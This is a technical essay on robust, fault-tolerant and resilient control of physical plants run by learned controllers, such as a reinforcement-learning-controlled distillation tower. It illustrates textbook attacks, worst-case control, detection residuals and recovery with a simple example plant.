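# Robust, Fault-Tolerant and Resilient Control of Machine-Learning Systems Under Attack

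## Physical systems run by learned controllers, and how they are attacked

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers sense and steer in a feedback loop, such as a power grid, car, drone or chemical works. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006, but *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2019) dates feedback control to machines such as the steam governor of 1788. For most of that time, engineers wrote the control rule by hand from equations for the process. Now they often train part of the rule on recorded data or by trial and error, and the result is a learned controller. An attacker who corrupts what such a controller receives or sends can move valves, brakes and circuit breakers, not just steal data.

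There are two broad ways to defend the control loop. A resilient controller detects a problem and corrects it, while a robust controller keeps the process out of danger under every disturbance up to a stated size, even if the disturbance goes undetected. Some researchers argue that resilience alone will not always prevent a catastrophe, but whether they are right depends a good deal on the loop and the attack.

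### The feedback loop

A distillation tower in Japan has most of the parts of a physical system run by a learned controller. ENEOS Materials uses the tower, at its Yokkaichi plant, to separate butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from a mixture of hydrocarbons. The company has to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure, and it wants to heat the tower with as much waste heat as it can. Conventional automatic controllers had not managed to do all of this at once. Operators therefore adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade-press article in Control Global.

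Control engineers call the physical process the plant, which here means the tower, not the facility around it. The plant's state is the set of quantities that determine how it will behave next, such as liquid level and temperature. Sensors measure some of these, with noise. In a typical loop, an estimator combines the readings, a model of the process and the commands already sent into a state estimate, the best available guess at the true state. The controller compares this estimate with a target and computes a command. Actuators, here the two valves, carry out the command, and the sensors measure again. A network connects these components.

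*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of research on resilience in these systems, describes the control cycle with three equations. The next state is x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where k counts time steps, u is the command and w is any other influence on the plant. The measurement is y(k) = h(x(k), v(k)), where v is sensor noise. The command is u(k) = π(x̂(k), r(k)), where x̂ is the state estimate and r is the target. The controller π receives the estimate x̂ rather than the true state x, and many attacks work by increasing the difference between them.

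ENEOS gave the two valves to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward for good results. Its engineers and the automation company Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator they built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, it moved the valves directly. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller first ran without interruption for 35 days in early 2022. It reports that the controller then ran for most of a year, in which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, with 40% less steam than under manual control. The controller has now run for more than four years.

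These numbers come from the seller and its customer (Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global article), and the steam comparison is with operators working by hand. Still, a trained policy is moving valves in a working chemical plant. ENEOS limits its commands with fixed rules, keeps the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic shut-offs) active, and lets operators switch it off. Both accounts describe a trial against weather and maintenance shutdowns, and Control Global adds daily changes in the feedstock, but neither describes an attempt to deceive the controller.

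### Where the learned parts sit

Direct control of this kind is unusual in industry. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, mostly lists learned models that detect early signs of equipment failure, forecast maintenance or recommend settings to an operator. But it also mentions small pre-trained models inside some modern local controllers, for tasks such as balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state.

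A learned part can do one of four jobs in the loop, and a mistake travels differently from each:

- **Perception.** A neural network in a car turns camera images into lanes and traffic signs. A mistake here corrupts the state estimate, and a flawless controller will then act on a false picture.
- **Forecasting.** Some vendors build in models that predict how the frequency of a power grid will move. A mistake prepares the operator or the controller for the wrong future.
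- **Control.** The ENEOS valves are the example. A mistake goes straight to the actuators, unless some limit stops it.
- **Attack detection.** A model compares incoming data with normal patterns and raises an alarm. A missed attack leaves somebody else's corruption uncorrected, and a false alarm can shut down a healthy plant.

Olowononi, Rawat and Liu (2021), in *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems*, point out that attackers can also fool learned detectors by tampering with their inputs, so detectors used as a defence need protection too.

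CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. That seems workable for a tower whose valves need adjusting every 15 minutes, but it helps much less in a car, which needs adjusting far more often.

### A small example plant

A one-line plant makes the attacks easier to follow:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, a single number that should stay near 0, such as a liquid level's deviation from its target. The command u(k) lies between −2 and 2 because valves and motors have limits. The ordinary disturbance w(k), such as a gust or a change in feedstock, lies between −1 and 1. The safe set, meaning the states in which the plant does no serious harm, runs from −6 to 6.

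The plant is unstable because each step multiplies the existing deviation by 1.2. Without control or disturbance, a state starting at x = 1 grows to 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on, passing 6 at the tenth step.

Control is easy while everything works. Suppose the controller reads x exactly and commands u = −1.2x, up to the limit of 2. The command cancels the drift, so the next state is w, and a plant that starts between −1 and 1 stays there.

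### Where an attacker can enter

Cardenas marks eight points of attack on a diagram of the loop: the sensors, the controller, the actuators, the physical process, the link from sensors to controller, the link from controller to actuators, the supervisory computers staff use to change settings, and the link to those computers. Attackers use a few basic methods at these points. The table shows each method applied to the example plant, starting from x = 1 with the simple controller above and no disturbance.

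| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the example plant does |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor data | The reading shows −2 whatever the true state | The controller commands +2; the state passes 6 at the third step |
| Replayed data | Old readings of 0, from a quiet period, replace the live ones | The command stays at 0; the state passes 6 at the tenth step |
| Altered commands | The actuator receives +2 in place of the real command | The state passes 6 at the third step |
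| Blocked signals | The actuator repeats the last command it received, −1.2 | The state returns to 0, overshoots and passes −6 at the fifth step |
| Delayed signals | Every command arrives one step late | The state swings to a little over 2 on either side and never settles |
| Changed controller code | The rule becomes u = +1.2x | The state passes 6 at the third step |

The false reading does exactly as much damage as seizing the actuator, although the attacker tampers only with a sensor. Blocking a signal can also do harm without any invented data, because the command of −1.2 that was right for x = 1 is wrong one step later.

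The attacks differ in what they demand. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, sort them by three resources: what the attacker knows about the system, which data the attacker can read, and which signals the attacker can change. A replay takes access to the channels, to record and then to overwrite them, but no model of the plant. Often the attacker pairs it with a physical push, such as pumping water out while the recorded level looks normal. With a push of +1 at every step, the replay in the table takes the example plant past 6 at the fourth step and not the tenth. Blocking takes even less: no knowledge and no eavesdropping. It is easy to notice, since data stop arriving, but Teixeira and colleagues add that staff may put it down to a poor network. (They model a blocked channel as the table does, with the receiving device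 holding the last value it got.)

Cardenas describes attacks that feed a sensor a false physical signal, such as sound that disturbs a drone's gyroscope, without breaking into any software. If the controller has learned components, an attacker can also search for small changes to an input that make a neural network give a wrong output, or tamper earlier with the training data or the stored model. CISA lists such tampering among the risks. Poisoning the training data amounts to changing the controller's code before the controller ever runs. Attackers have used several of the older attacks on real systems, including sewage pumps, uranium centrifuges and power grids.

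### Disturbance, fault, error, failure and attack

Control engineers and computer scientists define "error" differently, which matters here because the argument about resilience depends on controllers that correct errors. IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, which control engineers follow, defines an error as the difference between a measured or computed value and the true or specified one. Computer scientists mostly follow *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, which treats faults, errors and failures as a causal chain. A fault causes an error, which is the part of the system's state that the fault has made wrong. An error can in turn cause a failure, the event in which the system stops delivering correct service, though many errors never do.

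Bulusu applies the chain of fault, error and failure to physical systems. A fault is a deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal, an error is the resulting deviation in the estimated state, and a failure occurs when errors grow until they break a safety or mission requirement. These definitions fit the example plant well. A push of w = 0.7 is a disturbance, which is an uncontrolled input that the designer expects. A sensor stuck at 0 is a fault, the gap between x̂ and x is the error, and |x| > 6 is the failure. Altered commands fit less well, because the sensor readings and the estimate may be correct while the plant moves away from where it should be. "Error" therefore also has to cover the gap between where the plant is and where it should be.

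The controller cannot observe either gap directly if its sensor readings are false. It can compute the residual, which is the difference between the reading a model predicts and the reading the controller receives.

An attack is a deliberate corruption by someone who may know the system and its defences, but it can have the same mathematical form as an accident. Teixeira and colleagues write the plant as x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bũ(k) + Gw(k) + Ff(k), where x is the state, A, B, G and F are fixed matrices, ũ is the command that actually reaches the plant, w is noise, and f is either a fault or physical sabotage. An attacker chooses the values of f, and so can time the sabotage for the worst moment and coordinate it across components, unlike an accidental fault such as a worn valve. Cardenas gives this as the main reason why protections against accidents fall short against attacks, since they generally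 assume that failures are independent and not malicious. Teixeira and colleagues count an attack as successful if it drives the state out of the safe set, which is a stricter test than whether it disturbs the controller.

Barbeau, Carle and colleagues (2019) observe in *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* that an attack and a fault may have almost the same symptoms but require different responses. Replacing a broken sensor restores the system, but if someone is forging a working sensor's readings, the replacement will seem just as faulty.

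### The argument that resilience may not be enough

Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) write in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* that traditional control systems counter attacks with resilient or fault-tolerant controllers, which correct the system "via error observations". They add that in some applications such a controller "may not be sufficient to avoid a catastrophic failure", and that a system that is robust by design would ideally be better.

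They do not name the applications, and the reasons are mostly left for the reader to fill in. A fair reconstruction needs four premises:

1. **Correction can come too late.** By the time the controller has noticed the error and responded, no permitted command can be relied on to keep the plant in the safe set. Tan and colleagues give no argument about timing, so this premise is supplied.
2. **The error can be hidden.** A controller that corrects what it observes does nothing about what it cannot observe. This premise is supplied too, although Tan and colleagues mention in their survey of earlier work that attacks on actuators may go undetected when they run faster than the sensors sample.
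3. **Learned controllers recover badly.** Tan and colleagues do state this one. They write that a learned controller able to recover "may not be tractable", because these complex models tend to diverge a long way once they meet an undesirable trajectory. They offer it as an observation and run no test of recovery.
4. **A robust alternative can be built.** This is the stated aim of their paper, and they support it with a simulated lunar lander, trained while an artificial attacker alters its commands within a set budget.

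Late correction, a hidden error or a poor recovery would each be enough to make resilience fail in a given application. But these are reasons to prefer robustness only if a robust controller is available for the same application and the same attack. A lander that copes with altered commands within the budget might still crash under larger alterations or forged sensor readings.

The claim is also modest if read literally, because it covers only "some applications" and a single credible case would make it true. It is harder to establish how common such cases are. For that question, the premise about learned controllers matters less than the two supplied premises, delay and concealment, which threaten any controller that waits to observe an error, including one that engineers wrote by hand. If poor recovery by learned controllers were the only problem, a designer could let the learned controller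 run the plant in normal conditions and switch to a conventional one when something goes wrong, much as the operators at Yokkaichi can already do.

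## Robust control: a guarantee against every disturbance within a stated bound

Tan and colleagues' argument works only if a robust alternative exists. A robust controller's guarantee holds for a set of disturbances that the designer must choose in advance.

### A game against the worst disturbance

The designer starts with a set W of possible disturbances and a cost J that measures how badly things go, such as the largest deviation from the target. The designer then looks for the controller π whose worst result is the least bad:

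min over π of (max over w in W of J(π, w))

This is a zero-sum game between the controller and nature, because any loss for the controller counts as a gain for nature. At each step the controller chooses a command, and the disturbance then takes the most harmful value in W. Real weather does not respond to commands in this way, but a controller that can handle such an opponent can handle any weather within W. Designers can also include component failures in W, which is the idea behind passive fault tolerance.

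For the example plant, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with |w| at most 1 and |u| at most 2, suppose the aim is to minimize the size of the next deviation. For any command, the worst disturbance has size 1 and the same sign as 1.2x + u, so the worst next deviation is |1.2x + u| + 1. The best command is u = −1.2x, which leaves a worst case of 1. No controller can do better, because the disturbance comes after the command.

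That answer depends heavily on what W contains. If every command arrives one step late, the state never settles under u = −1.2x but still returns to 0 under the gentler rule u = −0.7x. A designer who expects delays may prefer the gentler rule, although it holds the state less tightly when there is no delay. The calculations below use u = −0.7x unless otherwise noted.

Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A*, trace robust control to Bulgakov, who asked in the 1940s how far bounded inputs could push a system by a given time. Gadzhiev and Stikhin turned the question into a game in the early 1960s. Mathematical difficulties then stalled progress until the 1980s, when Zames restated the problem in terms of frequencies.

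Designers can bound the disturbance by its total energy over time or by its size at each step. If energy is the sum of squared forces and the total budget is 9, the disturbance could be nine pushes of force 1 or one push of force 3. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II*, argue that an energy budget suits physical disturbances badly, because how hard the wind has already blown does not limit how hard it can blow later. They solve the version with a separate bound at each step, which is the kind of bound the example plant has. Their best controller has to solve an optimisation problem at each step instead of applying a fixed multiple of the state.

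Adversarial training, the method Tan and colleagues use, is the learned version of this game, with an artificial attacker replacing nature. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) uses a similar game to train a controller for a quadrotor drone.

### Worst-case amplification

H-infinity control, which grew out of Zames's work, measures how much a closed loop can amplify a disturbance. The H-infinity norm is

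‖T‖∞ = sup ‖z‖₂ / ‖w‖₂

where w is the disturbance, z is the output that should stay small, and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares over all time steps. "Sup" means the largest value the ratio can approach. In *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020), a controller has "attenuated" the disturbance if this norm is below a chosen threshold γ. The designer's task, as *Competitive Control* (2021) sets it out, is to find a controller that meets a given γ or establish that none exists.

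With u = −0.7x, the example plant becomes x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k). Take the state itself as the output, and start it at 0:

- A single push of 1 produces deviations of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a ratio of about 1.15.
- A push of 1 that reverses at every step ends in a swing of 0.67 either way, and the ratio approaches 0.67.
- A steady push of 1 drives the state towards 2, and the ratio approaches 2 the longer the push lasts.

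No disturbance does worse than the steady push, so the norm is 2. This holds only while the commands stay within the actuator's limits.

Errors in the model, such as a growth factor that differs from the designer's estimate of 1.2, need a different method. The designer can treat the error as a second system, Δ, connected in a loop with the plant and controller. Δ takes the state x as input and returns a disturbance, w = Δx. One trip round the loop multiplies the size of the signal by at most the gain of the plant and controller times the gain of Δ. By the small-gain theorem, the whole loop is stable if both systems are stable and this product is below 1.

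The example loop has a gain of 2, so it can tolerate any error with a gain below 1/2. *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems* (2024) calls this limit, 1 divided by the norm, the "robust stability margin". If the true growth factor is 1.2 + δ, each step multiplies the state by 0.5 + δ, so the loop loses stability once δ reaches 0.5. For negative δ, the condition is stricter than necessary. With δ = −1, the error has a gain of 1, but each step multiplies the state by −0.5, so the state still dies out.

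That caution is a drawback only if the designer knows which error is present. *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources* (2025), a paper on power systems, notes that the small-gain condition is conservative for one known system but necessary and sufficient for stability under every error within the bound.

### Regions the state cannot leave

Designers use invariant sets to show that the state stays in the safe set, here from −6 to 6. An invariant set is a region that the state cannot leave once inside. An amplification factor does not directly show whether the plant will be harmed.

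With u = −0.7x and |w| at most 1, the interval from −2 to 2 is invariant. From x = 2, the largest possible next state is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, and by symmetry the smallest from x = −2 is −2. A state that starts at 0 therefore stays between −2 and 2, however long the disturbance lasts and however it varies within that bound. The command never exceeds 1.4 in size, which is well inside the actuator's limit.

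This interval applies to one particular rule, but we can also ask which states some controller could keep safe. *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2019) uses the standard notion of a robust control invariant set, in which every state has a permitted command that keeps the next state in the set, whatever the disturbance. To find the largest such set, the designer starts with the safe set and discards every state from which the worst disturbance would force the system out of the set despite the best command. The designer then repeats this with the remaining states.

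In the example plant, the upper edge moves from 6 to 5.83, then 5.69, and converges to 5. The full command of −2 is just enough to hold the state there against a push of 1, since 1.2 × 5 − 2 + 1 = 5. A state of 5.5 is harmless in itself, but if the worst push continues, no permitted command can keep it below 6.

### Where the guarantee ends

If w stays at 2, twice the stated bound, the state goes from 0 to 2 and then to 3. At 3 the controller computes a command of −2.1, but the actuator can deliver only −2. That exactly cancels the disturbance, so the state then grows by its natural factor of 1.2 at every step, to 3.6, 4.32 and 5.18. Harm occurs at step six, when the state reaches 6.22.

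The proof is still correct, because it covered only pushes of up to 1. The controller can even withstand a steady push of up to about 1.43, the point at which its command reaches the limit. Slightly beyond that it fails slowly. A steady push of 1.5, for example, takes the state past 6 at step 17.

A better rule would help only for pushes up to a certain size. A worst-case push of size d can always leave a deviation of at least d, and cancelling the growth of that deviation takes a command of 1.2d. Once d exceeds about 1.67, the required command exceeds the limit of 2, so no robust control invariant set exists and no controller can contain the deviation under the worst disturbance. A designer who is worried about pushes of 2 therefore cannot solve the problem by specifying a more robust controller. The plant needs a stronger actuator or a change that makes it less unstable.

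### Making the worst command harmless

Tan and colleagues use "robust by design" to mean choosing a controller for a fixed plant, which is the case considered so far. The phrase can also mean changing the plant so that even the worst possible command does no harm, for instance with a weaker motor, a relief valve or a hard-wired limit. This difference matters a lot for security, because an attacker who replaces the controller's code removes any guarantee that depended on the controller, but the motor remains too weak to cause damage.

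Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, show how to choose such limits. The exact set of states the system could reach under commands within the actuator limits is too hard to compute, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid and tighten the limits until the ellipsoid does not overlap the dangerous states. They keep the ellipsoid as large as they can to preserve as much of the controller's freedom as possible.

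The case study simulates three vehicles travelling at 60 km/h, one metre apart. Each vehicle keeps its distance with its own radar or lidar, and also follows a second command based on data from a wireless network. The attacker falsifies this command. Two of the vehicles crashed when the command was limited to around 1 m/s². Tightening the limits to around 0.2 m/s² prevented the crash, but the vehicles took longer to reach the desired speed. The model assumes that the radar-based control keeps working, so the guarantee would not cover an attacker who corrupted that as well.

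In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) review a yes-or-no security test of this type, in which the system is secure if the states an attacker can reach do not overlap a dangerous set. They note that much of the literature assumes an attacker who knows the plant, controller and detector completely. This assumption is pessimistic, but it fits a worst-case guarantee.

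Kafash and colleagues also point out that if a plant is unstable without control, its set of reachable states is unbounded. In the example plant, the controller needs an actuator limit of at least 1.2 to hold the state against ordinary disturbances. But an attacker who holds the actuator at +1.2 takes the state from 0 past 6 at the fourth step, even without a disturbance. No limit is therefore both high enough for the controller and low enough to stop the attacker.

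A stable plant is easier to keep within bounds. If the growth factor were 0.8, a limit of 0.2 on the command would be enough. The command and the disturbance together could never exceed 1.2, so a state starting at 0 could never exceed 1.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 6. But performance would be much worse, because the best controller could only keep the worst deviation to 4 with this weaker actuator, compared with 1 with the original.

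### Cost

Zhu and Başar (2024), in *Disentangling Resilience from Robustness*, object that making a system robust to every attack takes too many resources, because the defender has to prepare for every weakness and an attacker needs only one. Even for accidents, the number of cases grows quickly with the number of simultaneous failures. A network with 100 links can have 100 different single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Zhu and Başar would use robustness for events that are foreseeable and practical to prepare for, and resilience for the rest.

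This is a good argument against trying to make everything robust, but a weaker one against making a system robust to a few catastrophic outcomes, which is all that Tan and colleagues' claim requires. Zhu and Başar accept something close to this when they write that the operator of a mission-critical energy system may reasonably pay for robustness against two simultaneous failures where an ordinary operator would not.

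Robust control can also reduce performance, because a controller that prepares for the worst disturbance is often more cautious than an average day requires. A larger W makes this worse. If the bound on w in the example plant rises from 1 to 1.5, the largest region that any controller can hold shrinks from ±5 to ±2.5. The operator would have to keep the plant much closer to its target, even on days without disturbances.

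### Limits of feedback itself

Some costs remain however much money the designer has. Feedback reduces the effect of disturbances at some frequencies and increases it at others. The sensitivity S(jω) measures this: its size is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω, so values below 1 are an improvement. Bode's integral fixes the total:

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0 if the plant and controller are stable on their own, and π Σ Re(p) if they are not

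The integral is over all frequencies from zero upwards, and the sum is over the unstable poles p, whose real parts are the rates at which deviations grow without control. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it, and an unstable plant adds to the amount of dirt that has to be moved.

In theory the designer could spread the amplification thinly over very high frequencies. Stein replies that real hardware follows commands accurately only up to some frequency, so the amplification has to fit below it. He gives the example of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings and an unstable pole at 6 radians per second. Its structure and computers allowed accurate control up to about 40 radians per second. From the integral alone, Stein calculates that any controller with the required performance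 at low frequencies had to amplify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.75. Several teams searched for a controller that met the usual safety margins, but none found one, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exception to the specification.

The example plant, which works in discrete steps, has the same trade-off. With u = −0.7x, the sensitivity is 0.4 for a steady push and about 1.5 for a push that reverses at every step. The more aggressive u = −1.2x lowers the sensitivity to 0.2 for the steady push but raises it to 2.2 for the reversing one.

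Stein also stresses that a limited actuator cannot stabilise an unstable plant from every starting state, which is what went wrong when w reached 2. Limits on how fast an actuator can move have a similar effect. A Gripen fighter prototype crashed on landing in 1989. Stein cites media reports that the hardware worked correctly but the control laws became unstable when the control surfaces could not move fast enough.

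LQG controllers minimise the average cost under random noise, and they estimate the state from noisy measurements. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that they have no guaranteed tolerance for error in the actuator's strength, although similar controllers with direct access to the whole state can always tolerate a certain amount. His counterexample has two state variables, and with suitable settings an arbitrarily small error makes the loop unstable.

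This weakened the case for controllers designed for average conditions more than the case for robust control. But it does mean that optimising performance does not by itself ensure robustness, so the designer has to require it explicitly and specify the errors it should cover.

### Attackers who ignore the bound

Perhaps the most serious objection is that attackers have no reason to stay inside W. Zhu and Başar borrow a distinction from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, between the Augustinian devil, which is chance and disorder that can do harm but obeys rules, and the Manichean devil, which cheats and conceals. They see robust control as a game against the Augustinian devil and argue that the Manichean devil calls for resilience.

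The min-max game suits neither the weather nor an attacker well. It assumes a strategic opponent, and Mannini and Rawlings point out that the weather is not one. An attacker is, but may easily exceed a bound of 1 if that number came from records of past gusts or changes in feedstock, because an attacker can create disturbances outside the usual range that such a bound describes.

Some bounds on an attack are physical. A valve can open only so far, and a motor has a maximum torque, no matter who sends the commands. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) therefore requires in its model that the controller's command plus whatever the attacker adds stay within the actuator's limits. Kafash and colleagues extend this reasoning to false sensor data, which affects the plant only by changing what the actuators do. A designer can therefore include the attack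 in the disturbance set W without guessing at the attacker's motives or skill.

This reply seems right for mechanical limits, but a robust controller may still not exist, because the physical bound may be too large. Trodden and colleagues study an attacker who takes over a share of the actuator's range and leaves the rest to the controller. For unstable plants of the kind they analyse, no defence works once that share exceeds 1 / (1 + ρ), where ρ is the plant's growth factor. Without the ordinary disturbance w, the threshold at ρ = 1.2 is about 45%, or 0.91 out of the example plant's range of 2. If w can also push with a force of 1, the threshold falls to about 18%.

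An attacker who controls half the range and can see the controller's commands can simply send the exact opposite of each one. The two cancel, and the plant drifts away on its own. Trodden and colleagues assume that the controller always knows the true state, so better detection would help only if it led to some other action, such as cutting off the attacker's access.

The reply also depends on where the actuator's limit is enforced. Kafash and colleagues note that attackers can install malware on the controller. If the limit is a number in the controller's software, the same malware could change it. A smaller motor or a hard-wired stop would still limit the actuator.

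## Fault-tolerant and resilient control: noticing an error and correcting it

Fault-tolerant and resilient controllers, unlike robust ones, usually have to detect a problem before they can respond to it. They predict the next sensor reading, compare it with the actual one, and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. They then identify which component is at fault and when the problem began, rebuild the state estimate from data that is still reliable, and retune or replace the control rule if necessary.

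### Residuals and alarms

The prediction usually comes from an observer, a model of the plant that runs alongside the real one and receives the same commands. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems*, give a standard form. Without its optional scaling terms, it is

r(k) = y(k) − Cx̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + Lr(k)

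As before, y is the reading, x̂ the state estimate and u the command. A and B model the plant, C converts a state into the expected sensor reading, and r is the residual. L determines how strongly each residual corrects the next estimate.

In the example plant, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), the sensor reads the state directly, so C = 1. If the designer sets L to 1.2, the observer predicts the next reading as 1.2y(k) + u(k), using only the previous reading and command. With a healthy sensor, the residual then equals the latest disturbance, which lies between −1 and 1, so an alarm that sounds when |r| > 1 will never be false.

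Suppose the sensor correctly reads 1 at step 0, but from step 1 an attacker makes it read −2. The controller uses u = −0.7x, and there is no disturbance. The predicted reading at step 1 is 0.5, so the residual is −2.5 and the alarm sounds. At step 2, the prediction starts from the false reading: 1.2 × (−2) + 1.4 = −1. The sensor reads −2 again, so the residual is only −1 and the alarm stops. But the true state has risen from 0.5 to 2, and it will reach 3.8 at step 3. An operator who dismissed the single alarm as a glitch would then see nothing wrong.

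A smaller L would make the estimate depend less on the false reading. But each step multiplies the estimate's error by 1.2 − L, so L has to exceed 0.2 for old errors to shrink.

Real residuals rarely have a hard limit like this because sensor noise is occasionally large, so the designer has to trade false alarms against detection delay. In the table, the residual without an attack follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, independently at each step, and an attack shifts its average by 2.

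| Size of residual that triggers the alarm | Average steps between false alarms | Average steps to detect the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 2 |
| 3 | 370 | 6 |
| 4 | 15,800 | 44 |

In a loop that runs 100 times a second, a threshold of 3 would produce a false alarm about every four seconds. Even a threshold of 4 would produce one every two or three minutes.

A cumulative rule works better against a persistent attack. One version computes S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − 1), with a mirror-image sum for negative residuals, and raises an alarm when either sum exceeds about 2.5. It gives false alarms about as often as the threshold of 3 but detects the same attack in about three steps instead of six. Lowering the 2.5 limit would still speed up detection but cause more false alarms.

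False alarms are a real problem if each one triggers a recovery. Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues warn in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning* that a carelessly designed detection stage can cause delays or false positives that greatly affect performance.

### Which part, and since when

An alarm does not identify which data are safe to use. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, a survey of 30 papers, that recovery requires knowing which components are corrupted and when the attack began. A separate residual for each sensor can help identify the corrupted components. The start time is harder to determine because a detector may need time to confirm an attack, so the alarm comes after the attack has begun. Lu and colleagues know of only one earlier method for dating the start of a sensor attack, which uses fluctuations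 in a neural network's attention scores.

In the example, dating the attack one step late is enough to ruin the recovery. Suppose the controller has stored its readings and commands, and the diagnosis is ready at step 3. If the diagnosis correctly dates the attack to step 1, the controller goes back to the trusted reading of 1 and applies the commands it has sent since, which were −0.7, 1.4 and 1.4. This gives 3.8, the true state. If the diagnosis dates the attack to step 2, the controller starts from the false reading of −2 and estimates the state as 0.2. Its commands are then close to zero, and the true state passes 6 at step 6.

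Identifying the attacked sensor is also difficult when a system combines several. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) study a pole balanced on a moving cart using a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial sensor. They map which sensors contribute to which parts of the state estimate. When the detector flags some parts and not others, they use this map and Bayes' rule to update the probability that each sensor is under attack.

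Suppose a sensor has a 1% chance of being under attack, and a detector raises an alert at 90% of steps during an attack and 5% otherwise. If the alerts are independent, one alert raises the probability of an attack to 15%, a second to 77% and a third to 98%. In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs, so Andersson and Dán let the chance of an alert depend on whether there was one at the previous step. A designer can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary data, but would need examples of attacks to measure how often the detector misses them, so Andersson and Dán treat that rate as unknown.

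If the probability stays in an uncertain middle range, their controller probes. It re-runs the estimator on a buffer of past data without the suspect sensor, then chooses a command that makes the predictions with and without that sensor differ as much as possible. The predicted next state must be safe in both cases. Probing works only if the effect of a command depends on the state, so it would not help in the example plant, where a command of 1 always adds 1.

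In experiments on the pole and cart, the method did better than estimators that only give suspicious readings less weight, especially in long attacks. Andersson and Dán assume the attacker cannot change the commands or disable the detector. The buffer presumably must also include data from before the attack, or the re-run will start from a contaminated estimate.

People can get the diagnosis wrong too. *Notional Examples and Benchmark Aspects of a Resilient Control System* (Rieger, 2010) describes a hypothetical grid dispatcher who receives a signal that a breaker has opened, although power is still flowing. The signal soon returns to normal. A repair crew finds a lock missing from the substation fence but the breaker working, and leaves. A week later the breaker opens along with several others, and a city loses power. An intruder had installed a wireless device in the substation. The first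 alarm had worked, but the crew checked the breaker and not the network.

### Retuning the controller

Once the fault is correctly diagnosed, the controller may also need to change. Suppose a worn actuator in the example plant delivers only three-quarters of each command. Under the old rule, u = −0.7x, a steady push of 1 slowly drives the state up past 6 at step 20. If the controller switches to u = −0.93x, the loop behaves almost exactly as it did before the fault, and the state stays within about 2 of its target.

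This is active fault-tolerant control, because the controller changes after a diagnosis. A designer who expects the wear could instead use u = −0.93x from the start, since this rule also works with a healthy actuator. This passive approach needs no alarm, but it handles delay less well, even when nothing is broken. If commands arrive one step late, swings shrink by less than 4% a step, compared with 16% under the gentler rule.

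Neither kind helps if the actuator loses half its strength, because its maximum effect is then 1, and holding the state against ordinary disturbances requires 1.2.

### From fault tolerance to resilience

Engineers developed fault-tolerant control for problems such as worn actuators. Li and colleagues describe its traditional aim as keeping sensors and actuators working despite technical faults. A designer can list many such faults in advance, and nobody is trying to hide them.

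In *Resilient Control Systems*, Rieger, Gertman and McQueen (2009) of Idaho National Laboratory wanted a term that also covered attackers. They rejected one earlier definition of resilience because it did not directly consider malicious actors, and another because it considered only intelligent adversaries. They defined a resilient control system as one that "maintains state awareness and an accepted level of operational normalcy" in the face of disturbances, including unexpected and malicious threats. State awareness here includes security, efficiency and compliance with rules, as well as an estimate of the plant's state.

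The definition does not mention recovery, which Rieger and colleagues treat as a premise of resilience. Their two examples are a rubber ball, which regains its shape unless the force on it exceeds its yield strength, and a surge tank between two chemical processes, which evens out the flow unless it runs empty or overflows. But neither has to detect anything, and the tank would fit the definition of a robust design at least as well.

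Rieger later argued that fault-tolerant control was not enough because the available methods of detecting and diagnosing faults did not consider malicious action. In his example, a group of sensors fails in a chemical reactor. The problem is easy to address if their readings jump to an extreme and set off an alarm, but the existing methods may not recognise the failure if the readings stay in the normal range.

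Zhao, Rieger and Zhu (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems*, distinguish fault tolerance from resilience by the predictability and origin of the problem. Fault tolerance usually deals with anticipated failures that arise inside the system, from causes such as fatigue, corrosion and manufacturing flaws. Resilience deals with unpredictable events from outside, such as cyber-attacks, natural disasters and terrorism. Zhao et al. accept that the concepts overlap for some events. The two criteria can also conflict, since a replay attack comes from outside but is well documented, while a software bug is internal but may be unforeseen.

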